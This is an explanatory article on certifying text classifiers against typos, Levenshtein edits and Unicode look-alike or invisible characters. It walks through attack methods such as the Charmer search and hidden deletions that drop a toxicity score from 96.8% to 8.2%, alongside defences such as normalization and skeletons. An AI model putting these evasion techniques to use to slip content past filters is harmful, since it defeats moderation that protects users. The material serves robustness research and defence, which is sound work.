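# Certifying text models against typos and other character-level edits

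## What a guarantee against typos says

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an edit of one or two characters that would hardly slow a human reader can change the label. Research on certified robustness tries to rule this out. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to one input text and to every altered version in a stated collection, called the perturbation set.

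*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives four examples of a single-character edit changing the answer of a classifier that has no guarantee against typos. The classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and sorts short news texts into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It places a sentence beginning "Elections in Spain" under World with a probability that rounds to 1. Inserting the digit 2, so that the sentence begins "E2lections in Spain", moves it to Sci/Tech with probability 0.986. Replacing the n of "TensorFlow" with a space moves a question about software to Sports (0.997). Inserting a backslash into "tweet" moves a sentence about Tesla's share price from Business to Sci/Tech. Replacing the y of "today's" with a K moves a basketball report from Sports to World, though only narrowly (0.538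 against 0.462).

### Counting edits

A character edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other. For example, "Elections" and "E2lections" are at distance 1.

When two words differ in several places the minimum is less obvious, and the standard way to find it is to fill in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one word and the first j characters of the other. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and in the same way D(0, j) = j. Every other cell follows from three of its neighbours:

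D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of the first word equals the j-th character of the second, and 1 if it does not. The options correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. For "form" (down the side) and "from" (along the top) the table comes out like this:

| | – | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
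| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 2: substitute both middle letters, or delete the o and put it back after the r.

A typist, though, makes this mistake in a single slip, by hitting two keys in the wrong order. Some methods therefore count a swap of two neighbouring characters as one edit. The recurrence then allows D(i, j) to be D(i−2, j−2) + 1 as well, when the last two characters of one beginning are the last two of the other in reverse order. In the table above, this lowers the cell that compares "for" with "fro" from 2 to D(1, 1) + 1 = 1, and the bottom right cell also falls to 1. Under Levenshtein distance, which doesn't count a swap as one edit, a certificate must allow at least two edits to cover "from" typed for "form".

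The unit in which edits are counted matters as much as the operations allowed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, count edits in whole words separated by spaces, so a guarantee against three edits covers three words inserted, deleted or replaced. A misspelled word counts as one edit, however many of its letters are wrong. But a single space typed into the middle of a word, like the one that broke "TensorFlow", splits it in two and counts as two edits: a replacement and an insertion.

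### A budget for the whole text, or one for each word

A guarantee also needs a limit on how much the attacker may change, and the literature uses two quite different ones.

The simpler limit is k edits anywhere in the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues state the resulting condition in terms of the scores a classifier f gives to each label. For a text S with correct label y, they require

f(S′)_y − max over ŷ ≠ y of f(S′)_ŷ > 0, for every S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k

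where d is the Levenshtein distance in characters. In words, the correct label must keep the highest score on every text within k edits. The largest k for which a method can prove this at a given text is the certified radius there.

The distance is symmetric, so such a certificate is useful on text that an attacker may already have edited, even if the original is unavailable. Suppose the classifier provably gives the same label to every text within two edits of the message it received. If the attacker made at most two edits, the original is one of those texts and would have had the same label.

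*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead allows the attacker one edit in every word. The attacker may insert a lowercase letter, delete a character, substitute any letter or swap two adjacent characters, as long as the word's first and last characters stay the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable".

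Each limit permits changes that the other excludes. The permitted version of the film review is five Levenshtein edits from the original (the swap in the last word counts as two), so a certificate for k = 4 does not cover it, and in a longer text the per-word rules would permit many more edits. But the per-word rules exclude two typos in the same word, any change to a first letter, and "E2lections", because 2 is not a letter. Percentages proved under the two limits are therefore not comparable, even on the same test data.

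### Robust, attack and certified accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly as written. Robust accuracy is the share for which it labels every member of the perturbation set correctly, so an input counts as wrong if even one misspelling causes an error. Robust accuracy is the quantity people usually want, but computing it usually takes too long because the number of altered versions grows exponentially with the number of edits.

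Two other measures are easier to compute than robust accuracy. Attack accuracy is the share of inputs the model still gets right after a particular search for a harmful edit. The search tries only part of the perturbation set and can miss harmful edits, so attack accuracy is never below robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and that are proved robust. A sound proof exists only for inputs that are robust, so certified accuracy is never above robust accuracy.

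Ten invented inputs show how these fit together:

| Inputs | Correct as written | Correct after the attack | Correct on every altered version | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8–9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |
| Share | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

Inputs 5 and 6 are robust, but the proof method is too coarse to prove it. Input 7 has a harmful misspelling that the attack failed to find. Someone who could not run the exhaustive check would know only that robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%.

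In practice, either bound on robust accuracy can be loose. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained small character-level networks on AG-News, a standard collection of news items in four topics, and the best of them labelled 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. With one character edit allowed, a strong attack left 62.20% correct. Trying every possible edit gave a robust accuracy of 62.07%, so the attack had found nearly every vulnerable text. The certificate proved only 38.80% of texts robust, missing more than a third of those that were. With two edits allowed, the exhaustive check ran out of time, so robust accuracy is known only to lie between the certified 13.93% and the 46.47% left correct by the attack.

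The opposite case, in which a model withstands an attack but isn't robust, is more worrying because it looks like success. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a film-review classifier on adversarial examples, which are misspelled texts chosen by an attack during training to do the most damage. The attack could replace up to three characters, each with one from a neighbouring key. The trained model kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose substitutions, but an exhaustive check of the same perturbation set put its robust accuracy at 25.8%. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flips the model's classification from negative to positive. The team also trained a network so that its robustness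 could be proved. It scored 73.1% both under attack and on the exhaustive check, though this training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by about five points.

### Why a new attack cannot break a sound certificate

The evidence for an empirical defence, such as adversarial training or a spelling corrector, is that certain attacks failed to defeat it, and a better attack may succeed. A certificate covers every member of the perturbation set, so no attack within that set can succeed unless the proof or the code contains an error. An attacker may still succeed by making edits outside the set.

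Spelling correctors show how an empirical defence can fail. Jones and colleagues placed a published corrector in front of BERT and measured an average accuracy of 78.2% on clean text across six language tasks. A fairly limited search for one typo per word reduced this to 35.3%. Part of the drop comes from allowing typos in every word, since the corrector's designers had considered attacks on at most two words per sentence. The 35.3% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the true figure is probably well below it. Jones and colleagues' own system reached 71.3% robust accuracy and 76.1% accuracy on clean text on the same tasks.

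Certificates differ in how firm they are. In *SoK*, a survey of certified methods for neural networks, Li, Xie and Li (2020) call a method deterministic if it never certifies an input that has a harmful alteration. A probabilistic method may do so, with a probability below a threshold fixed in advance. The randomness comes from the method's own sampling, not from the input. In *CERT-ED*, for example, Huang and colleagues delete words at random, classify 4,000 of the shortened texts and infer a certified radius at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, up to fifty in every thousand texts could, on average, receive a wrong certificate. More samples or a stricter threshold can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

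Li and colleagues also separate complete from incomplete methods. If a complete method fails to certify an input, a harmful alteration exists. Trying every altered text is a complete method. For neural networks in general, deciding whether a harmful alteration exists is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect a complete method that stays fast as networks grow. Most practical methods are incomplete. Many replace the perturbation set with an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains it, and prove that the label is constant there. If the proof fails, the input may be fragile, or the proof may have failed only because the larger set includes points that correspond to no misspelling.

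### What the model reads

So far the classifier has been a function of characters, which is accurate for several of the certified systems, but modern language models mostly read subword pieces. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often whole common words and fragments of rare ones, and the network receives the sequence of pieces. The most common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). The University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* give the steps: begin with single characters, count all adjacent pairs in a large body of text, merge the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. If "t" and "h" merge early, "th" and "e" can merge later, and "the" becomes one piece. BPE lets the model spell out words it has never seen, but changing one character can alter how many pieces there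 are and where they begin, which complicates any proof that compares two inputs position by position.

### From broken translations to certified classifiers

The alarm about typos came from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) fed misspelled text to three translation systems and scored the output in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Nematus, a leading system that read text as BPE pieces, scored 34.22 from German to English. Swapping two letters in every word of four letters or more lowered the score to 3.39, and replacing one letter in each word with a neighbouring key lowered it to 0.61. Real misspellings, inserted in about 40% of the words, lowered it to 10.68. The artificial typos were random rather than chosen by an attacker, and a native German speaker translated a scrambled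 test sentence without trouble, having never seen it before.

Spell-checking recovered only part of the loss. On German text with human errors, Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6, and correcting the text first raised it to 25.0. Training on noise also helped, but mainly against the kind of noise in the training data. After Belinkov and Bisk trained one of their French models on keyboard typos, its score rose from 4.27 to 29.75 on keyboard typos but only from 12.58 to 13.16 on human errors. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found better transfer in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, where artificial noise made a model markedly more robust to texts full of real misspellings. These gains are averages over the errors in a test set and don't guarantee anything about a single sentence.

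Belinkov and Bisk's French model was guaranteed by construction to withstand only one kind of error, the reordering of letters within a word. It represented each word by the average of its characters, so "noise" and "nosie" were the same input and swapping one for the other could not change the translation.

Proofs for text classifiers followed in September 2019. Huang and colleagues certified shallow networks that classified film reviews and news, but only against substitutions. To their knowledge, these were the first formally verified networks in language processing. In the same month, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) certified models against the replacement of whole words in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Many papers on word substitution have appeared since, with *S-GBT* (2026) among the latest. Insertions and deletions took longer to certify because they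 change the length of the text, and the 2019 proofs assume a fixed length.

### Outside every budget

No certificate of this kind covers paraphrase. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) sort attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences, and paraphrase belongs in the sentence group. "Spaniards go to the polls" reports much the same news as "Elections in Spain", but the two are far more than one or two character edits apart. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrasing attacks from their specification.

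A small edit can also change the meaning of a text. Substituting one letter turns "I would not watch it again" into "I would now watch it again". If a sentiment classifier has a certificate of radius one at the first sentence, it provably gives both sentences the same label, so one of the labels is wrong. Robust accuracy has the same defect, since it counts labelling both sentences correctly as a failure. How often this matters varies by task. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, whereas the signs of fake news are usually spread over the whole article.

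## How many misspelled versions a text has, and when all can be checked

The most direct way to certify a text is to run the classifier on every altered version. How long this exhaustive check takes depends on the number of versions, which is easy to calculate for one edit.

### One edit

A string of n characters over an alphabet of q characters has n(q − 1) possible single-character substitutions, because each character can change to any of q − 1 others. Each substitution produces a different string.

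Different insertions can produce the same string. For example, adding a "t" before or after the "t" in "cat" gives "catt". Each result is counted once if a new character may go in front of an existing one only when the two differ, and any character may go at the end. This rule still covers every result, because an insertion that breaks it can move right, past the matching character, without changing the string. For a string of n characters over an alphabet of q characters, the count is n(q − 1) + q, or equivalently 1 + (n + 1)(q − 1), so it depends on the string's length but not on its letters. Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, prove the general formula for t insertions, which goes back to Levenshtein: the sum of C(n + t, i)(q − 1)^i for i from 0 to t.

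The number of different strings that a single deletion can produce depends on the letters in the text. Removing either l from "hello" gives "helo", and all deletions within a run, an unbroken stretch of one character, likewise give the same string. There is therefore one result per run. *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) gives the example 1120212, which has seven digits but only six runs.

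With r runs, and counting the unaltered string as well, the number of strings within one edit is

N₁ = n(q − 1) + [1 + (n + 1)(q − 1)] + r + 1 = (2n + 1)(q − 1) + r + 2

With at most one character inserted, deleted or replaced, and an alphabet of the 26 lowercase letters, "cat" has 180 versions: 75 with a replacement, 101 with an insertion, 3 with a deletion, and the original. A text of 240 characters over an alphabet of 50 has about 23,800 versions.

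### More edits

There are 14,206 strings within two edits of "cat": 3 of length one, 100 of length two, 2,001 of length three, 5,726 of length four and 6,376 of length five. Each edit has about N₁ options and the order of the edits rarely matters, so k edits give roughly N₁^k / k! strings. For "cat", this estimate is 180² / 2 = 16,200.

Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, prove a bound of the same shape, (2q − 1)^k n^k / k!. The factor 2q − 1 matches the q − 1 substitutions, q − 1 insertions and one deletion possible at each position. Their bound covers only the condensed neighbourhood, a subset that leaves out any string whose beginning is already in the set. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds on the full set, but they are loose. For "cat" and two edits, the lower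 bound is 703 and the upper bound is 59,049.

No simple formula gives the exact number of strings within k edits of a text for every k. Pi and Zhang list the few mixtures of insertions, deletions and substitutions whose exact counts are known. For larger k, an exact count needs an algorithm, usually one based on a Levenshtein automaton. The automaton reads a candidate string one character at a time and accepts it if it lies within k edits of the original. In the construction given in *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018), each state records a position in the original word and the number of errors so far, so "abc" with up to two edits has 4 × 3 = 12 states.

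One string can reach several states at once, since a wrong letter may be a substitution or an insertion. To count strings and not routes, the algorithm has to follow the whole set of reachable states. That amounts to keeping one row of the distance table from the previous section, with the candidate string down the side and every entry above k written as k + 1. For "cat" and one edit, the row before any reading is 0 1 2 2, where 2 means "two or more". The first letter of the candidate then leads to one of only three rows:

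| First letter | Next row | Endings that stay within one edit |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 0 1 2 | 129 |
| a | 1 1 1 2 | 3 ("t", "at", "cat") |
| any of the other 24 | 1 1 2 2 | 2 ("at", "cat") |

The total is 129 + 3 + 24 × 2 = 180, as before, where 129 is the one-edit count for "at". The saving comes from the last line, where 24 letters share a row and the algorithm handles them together.

On long texts, even this takes a lot of computation. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues needed set sizes to compare certificates built on different distances. They used a lower bound because an automaton would have improved it by only about one order of magnitude.

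Counting is also much easier than checking. The automaton can treat those 24 letters alike because the strings they produce are equally far from "cat", but a neural network may label each string differently, so an exhaustive check has to run the network on all of them.

### One typo in every word

Under the rules of Jones and colleagues, which allow one typo per word and fix its first and last characters, the same formulas apply to the letters in between. Swaps of neighbours add a few more versions. For "the movie was miserable" the counts are:

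| Word | Letters in between | Substitutions | Insertions | Deletions | Swaps | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | h | 25 | 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| movie | ovi | 75 | 101 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 182 |
| was | a | 25 | 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | iserabl | 175 | 201 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 390 |

The attacker chooses a version of each word independently, so a four-word sentence can have 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions.

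Jones and colleagues report an average of 10^97 misspelled versions per text on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. An earlier, narrower rule, which allows typos in at most two words per sentence, gives an average of 5 million. The 10^97 average reflects the longest reviews more than typical ones. At around 200 versions per word, a text needs some 42 words to reach that number, but the average SST-2 sentence has only about 106 characters. A typical sentence of 20 words would have about 10^46 versions, still far too many to list.

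### Running the check

Whether an exhaustive check is possible depends heavily on which edits are allowed. Huang and colleagues allowed only substitutions by neighbouring keys, and in their experiments the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has only 2,951 versions with up to three typos. One permitted replacement for each of the sentence's 26 letters would give that total, with 26 ways to change one letter, 325 to change two and 2,600 to change three.

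Under the same keyboard rule, one edit gives at most 206 versions of any SST-2 text and 722 of any AG-News text. In their 2025 paper on certificates, Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed deletions, as well as insertions and substitutions using any character in the data, which raised the maxima to 33,742 and 85,686.

Allowing more edits soon produces too many versions to check. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) counted 20,252,321,116 versions of a 300-character text with up to four deletions and one substitution by a neighbouring key. To keep their exhaustive tests feasible, they restricted the edits to the first 30 or 35 characters of each AG-News text. On SST-2 they allowed edits anywhere in the text, but only one of each kind.

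The 2025 paper shows most clearly how much work exhaustive checking takes. Its networks are small, with a single convolutional layer that takes characters as input. The figures below are for one edit and for the networks labelled p = 2. The label refers to the norm used in the paper's Lipschitz bound, which limits how much an edit can change the scores. IMDB is a collection of full-length film reviews, and Fake-News is a collection of news articles. The Charmer attack tries only a fraction of the misspelled versions.

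| Data | Exhaustive check, seconds per text | Charmer, seconds per text | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy after Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.23 | 2.09 | 48.78% | 48.81% |
| AG-News | 29.12 | 7.32 | 62.07% | 62.20% |
| IMDB | 261.99 | 16.24 | 46.73% | 46.87% |
| Fake-News | 1,224.45 | 73.52 | 88.67% | 88.67% |

At 29 seconds per text, checking a thousand AG-News items takes about eight hours. A thousand Fake-News articles would take two weeks, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked only 50. Longer texts take longer to check because they have more versions and each version takes longer to process.

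The exhaustive check ran out of time on all four collections when two edits were allowed. AG-News texts average about 240 characters. Assuming an alphabet of around 50, a rough estimate is that the one-edit check gets through about 800 versions a second. Two edits would give around 280 million versions of each text, which would take about four days to check at that speed.

### The Charmer attack

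Charmer comes from the 2024 paper by Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues. It builds up a harmful text one edit at a time:

1. Place an empty slot before, between and after the characters, which gives 2n + 1 positions. Writing a character into a slot is an insertion, overwriting a character is a substitution, and emptying its position is a deletion.
2. Test each position by writing a space there, or by deleting the space if there already is one. Record the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one.
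3. Keep the 20 positions where this difference is largest, and try every character of the alphabet, as well as deletion, at each of them.
4. Keep the single most damaging result. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise start again from the altered text, up to k times.

For a text of 240 characters and an alphabet of 50, one round of Charmer needs 481 + 20 × 51 = 1,501 runs of the classifier, compared with about 23,800 for the exhaustive check. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried values from 1 to 70 on a BERT classifier for SST-2 and chose 20 positions because larger values made the attack only slightly more successful. With up to ten edits, Charmer changed the label of every SST-2 sentence this model had classified correctly, using 1.47 edits on average.

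In the 2025 experiments, Charmer's gap from the exact answer on AG-News corresponds to four missed texts in 3,000 checks, since the figures are averages over three networks and 1,000 texts each. Across all four collections and three norms in the paper, the largest gap was 0.17 percentage points. For one edit on networks like these, Charmer gives a good estimate of robust accuracy with much less computation than an exact check.

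The same may not hold for two edits. With one edit, Charmer tries every character at the top 20 positions, so it can fail only if every harmful edit lies elsewhere. With two, it also chooses the first edit and keeps it while searching for the second. It can therefore miss pairs of edits that do little separately but change the label together, so the accuracies after two edits may be well above the true ones.

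The networks matter too, because none of them had trained against Charmer, and an attack can become a much worse guide to robust accuracy once a model has trained against it, as with HotFlip in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues measured HotFlip's error on SST-2 before and after such training, allowing one swap of neighbouring characters and one substitution by a neighbouring key. An ordinary network kept 36.5% accuracy against HotFlip but 23.0% on the exhaustive check. After training on HotFlip's own examples, the network kept 63.9% against the attack but only 34.8% on the exhaustive check. Training raised robust accuracy by about 12 points, but it also widened the gap between the two measurements from 13.5 points to 29.1.

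### How hard the exact question is

For a fixed number of edits k, the number of misspelled versions of a text of length n grows roughly as n^k. Checking them all therefore takes polynomial time in n, though this is already impractical at k = 2 or 3. The problem becomes hard in the formal sense when the number of allowed edits grows with the text, as it does when each word may contain one typo.

A small construction shows this. Suppose every word has two permitted spellings, one standing for "true" and the other for "false", so that each version of the text assigns a truth value to every word. Now take a logical formula made of clauses, each listing three conditions of which at least one must hold. A network with one hidden layer can compute

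score = ½ − Σ over clauses of max(0, 1 − number of conditions met)

Each violated clause subtracts 1 and satisfied clauses subtract nothing, so the score is positive only if the spelling satisfies the whole formula. A method that could always decide whether some respelling makes the score positive could therefore decide whether a given formula of this kind can be satisfied, and that problem is NP-complete. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, citing a 2019 result by Lei and colleagues, state that finding adversarial text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers.

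Exact solvers for neural networks translate the network into a mixed-integer program or a set of logical constraints and search for a violation. Huang and colleagues describe these methods as computationally demanding and difficult to scale, and use looser bounds instead.

Some simpler models can be checked exactly without listing every version. If a classifier adds up a separate contribution from each word, the worst version of the text consists of the worst version of each word. For "the movie was miserable", that means scoring 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 words instead of 431,842,320 sentences. If the attacker may misspell only k words, the worst case changes the k words whose scores can fall furthest. With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score.

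All misspelled versions can also be checked for a keyword filter if the filter is a finite automaton. A program can run the filter and the Levenshtein automaton side by side and search for a reachable pair of states where the text is within k edits of the original but the filter's answer is different. For a filter with 100 states, a 240-character message and up to two edits, there are at most 100 × 241 × 3 = 72,300 pairs.

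The remaining option is to keep a complicated model but reduce the number of different inputs it can receive. Jones and colleagues give a word and most of its typos the same representation before passing them to the classifier. They then compute BERT's exact robust accuracy by running it once on each distinct representation of a text that typos can produce. All but 0.009% of their test texts have at most 10,000 such representations.

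## Unicode normalization against look-alike and invisible characters

The simplest way to reduce the number of different inputs is to convert every text to a standard form before classifying it. This gives a one-line proof of robustness to any number of edits that change how a computer stores a text but barely change how it looks.

### Code points, glyphs and tokens

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin letter a is U+0061. An encoding turns code points into bytes. The most common one, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per code point, and about 98% of websites use it, according to *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025). A font supplies the glyph, the shape on the screen.

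Homoglyphs are characters with the same or nearly the same glyph. For example, the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) looks like the Latin a in most fonts. Other code points have no glyph, including the zero-width space (U+200B) and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which control whether neighbouring characters connect. Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and some of these controls display a stretch of text in the reverse of its stored order.

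A tokenizer works on stored code points, so it can process two words differently even if they look identical to a reader. If its vocabulary has one piece for "paypal", a version with a Cyrillic а does not match it, and the tokenizer breaks the word into rarer fragments or inserts a marker for unknown text. A zero-width space inside a word can also split it. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google Translate, which correctly left "paypal" as "PayPal" in Russian but produced "папа" ("father") when the word contained one Cyrillic а.

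### Attacks that leave the text looking the same

Spammers had occasionally used such tricks to get past filters. Boucher and colleagues turned them into a general attack on language models, using invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and hidden deletions. A reordering stores letters in a different order and adds direction controls that restore the original order on screen. A hidden deletion adds a character followed by a backspace, which removes the character from the display but not from the stored text.

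The attack needs only the model's output. It starts with 32 random sets of alterations, recombines them for up to ten rounds and keeps the set that does the most damage. Boucher and colleagues ran it with up to five alterations per text on five open-source and three commercial systems, covering translation, toxic comment detection and three other tasks. One alteration could seriously degrade a vulnerable system, and three were enough to break most of the systems. Hidden deletions in "You are a coward and a fool" lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. On a task with three possible answers, five alterations produced the attacker's chosen answer in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about a third for unaltered text.

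In these experiments, one reordering counts as a single alteration but inserts ten characters. Five alterations can therefore insert fifty characters, which a certificate for one or two character edits would not cover.

Current chatbots often understand text that contains homoglyphs, but not always. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) replaced nearly every character of a textbook problem about irrational numbers with look-alikes. ChatGPT and Gemini still solved it, possibly because they had memorized it. When the researchers changed the problem to concern 7x instead of x and replaced only the 7 with a look-alike, ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved the textbook version.

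### The proof

Let c be a function that rewrites a text into a standard form, and let the classifier f read only rewritten text. The whole system is then g(x) = f(c(x)). If c(x′) = c(x) for every allowed alteration x′ of a text x, it follows that

g(x′) = f(c(x′)) = f(c(x)) = g(x).

This is true for any f, however large, because f receives the same input both times. The tokenizer runs after c, so it produces the same tokens. The certificate is deterministic and needs no special training, but it applies to g, not to f alone.

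If a single edit never changes the output of c, then any number of such edits leaves it unchanged. For example, if inserting a zero-width space anywhere in any text never changes the standard form, then a text with 1,000 zero-width spaces has the same standard form as one with 999, and so on down to none. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters. An attacker can always add more, so the perturbation set is infinite and can't be checked exhaustively, but a single run of the classifier covers all of it.

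The robust accuracy of g over this perturbation set equals its ordinary accuracy. But because c discards some differences between texts, g must give the same label to any two texts with the same standard form, even if they mean different things.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues attacked. They suggest that the most likely explanation is that the tokenizers discard those characters. If so, these tokenizers already applied a limited version of c, probably by accident.

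They also tested a more ambitious defense, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. Texts that produce identical images must be read back as the same text. On their translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or hidden deletions. It also stopped most homoglyph attacks, but a homoglyph whose image differs slightly can still be read as a different character. Recognition errors lowered translation scores on unaltered text by 6.2%.

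### One string through each step

Most systems would use tools that need less computation and work directly on the code points. The Unicode standard defines four normalization forms based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings should always look and behave the same. For example, é can be one code point or an e followed by a combining accent. Compatibility equivalents stand for the same abstract characters but may look different, like the single character ﬁ and the two letters f and i.

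NFD splits characters into their canonical parts, and NFC splits them and then recombines them where possible. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants.

Suppose an attacker disguises "film café" by replacing "fi" with the single character ﬁ, replacing the Latin a with a Cyrillic а followed by a zero-width space, and writing é as an e plus a separate accent. Each row below starts from the result of the row above.

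| Step | Stored text | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| None | ﬁ, l, m, space, c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, e, accent | 10 |
| NFC | ﬁ, l, m, space, c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, é | 9 |
| NFKC | f, i, l, m, space, c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, é | 10 |
| Remove ignorable characters | f, i, l, m, space, c, Cyrillic а, f, é | 9 |
| Skeleton | f, i, l, r, n, space, c, a, f, e, accent | 11 |

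According to the Unicode Consortium, normalization leaves most characters unchanged. NFC repairs only the accent, while NFKC also replaces the ligature ﬁ and would turn fullwidth or bold mathematical letters into plain ones. NFKC does not change the Cyrillic а, because it is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. The next step removes every character with the Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which includes zero-width characters and direction controls.

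The last step is the skeleton algorithm from Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). Its core has four parts:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Remove the ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype from a table of look-alikes called confusables.txt. Characters not in the table stay as they are.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

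An undisguised "film café" has the same skeleton, so a classifier that reads skeletons cannot treat the two strings differently.

### What the skeleton destroys

The last row contains "rn" because the table maps "m" to "rn", which looks similar in many fonts. A bug report by the GitHub user michaelbutler shows this pairing in a data file of confusables. The table can't map "rn" to "m" because it replaces only single characters.

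As a result, "modern" and "modem" both become "rnodern", and "stern" and "stem" both become "stern". The table also maps the digit 1 and the capital I to a lowercase l. Nearly every sentence would contain misspelled words, so a model trained on ordinary English would probably be less accurate unless it was retrained on skeletons, though the guarantee would still hold.

The Unicode Consortium designed skeletons for comparing identifiers such as domain names, where a match may reveal an imitation. It warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

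A more practical choice for a classifier is a table that maps foreign look-alikes to Latin letters and leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits unchanged. Creanga and Dinu (2026) use a short table of this kind in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) use a larger one that also covers Greek and stylized letters. Such a table keeps "modern" and "modem" distinct, but the guarantee no longer covers an attacker who writes "rn" for "m".

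No table of look-alikes is complete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the software developer paultendo compared images of characters and found hundreds of missing look-alikes, 377 of them for l, i or j. Some look-alikes are sequences of characters, which a table of single characters cannot handle. The Unicode Consortium's example is the Tamil word *shri*, which has two spellings that look identical on some common platforms.

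### Order, repeated passes and versions

The order of the steps can change the result. NFKC converts the long s (ſ) of 18th-century printing to s, but confusables.txt maps it to f. "teſt" therefore becomes "test" if NFKC runs first and "teft" if the confusables.txt mapping runs first. Paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* lists all the characters with this problem, most of them stylized versions of I, 0 and 1.

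Simply deleting direction controls can also leave text that differs from what the reader saw. In one of Boucher and colleagues' examples, the stored text ends in a direction control followed by 4321, and the reader sees "account 1234", but deleting the control leaves 4321. The full skeleton algorithm avoids this by first putting the characters into display order, using Unicode's rules for mixed-direction text. Similarly, the program has to carry out hidden deletions, because removing only the backspace would leave the extra character in place.

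The whole pipeline should also be idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing (c(c(x)) = c(x)). The proof holds without this property, but a text and its standard form could then get different labels. This matters when text goes through the pipeline twice, for example if a forum normalizes posts before storing them and a filter normalizes them again before classifying them.

Combining idempotent steps does not always give an idempotent pipeline. The pipeline in the table above runs NFKC before removing ignorable characters. If an attacker puts a zero-width space between an e and its accent, NFKC cannot join them. The next step removes the space but leaves the e and the accent as two code points, and only a second pass would turn them into é. Stopping after one pass would also break the guarantee, because inserting one invisible character would change the output. Removing ignorable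 characters before NFKC solves both problems.

The Unicode Consortium states that the four-part core of its algorithm is idempotent, although production problems sometimes broke this property in the data before version 7.0. The full skeleton is not idempotent for Hebrew because the first pass reverses a word to put it into display order and a second pass reverses it back.

Finally, everyone who relies on the guarantee must use the same version of the data. Skeletons can change between versions, and the Unicode Consortium tells implementers to recompute stored ones after every update. Updates are frequent, with the current version replacing the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) after less than a year. If a filter compares a new message's skeleton with one computed under an older table, the two may differ even though the original texts should match.

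### Emoji, Persian and mixed scripts

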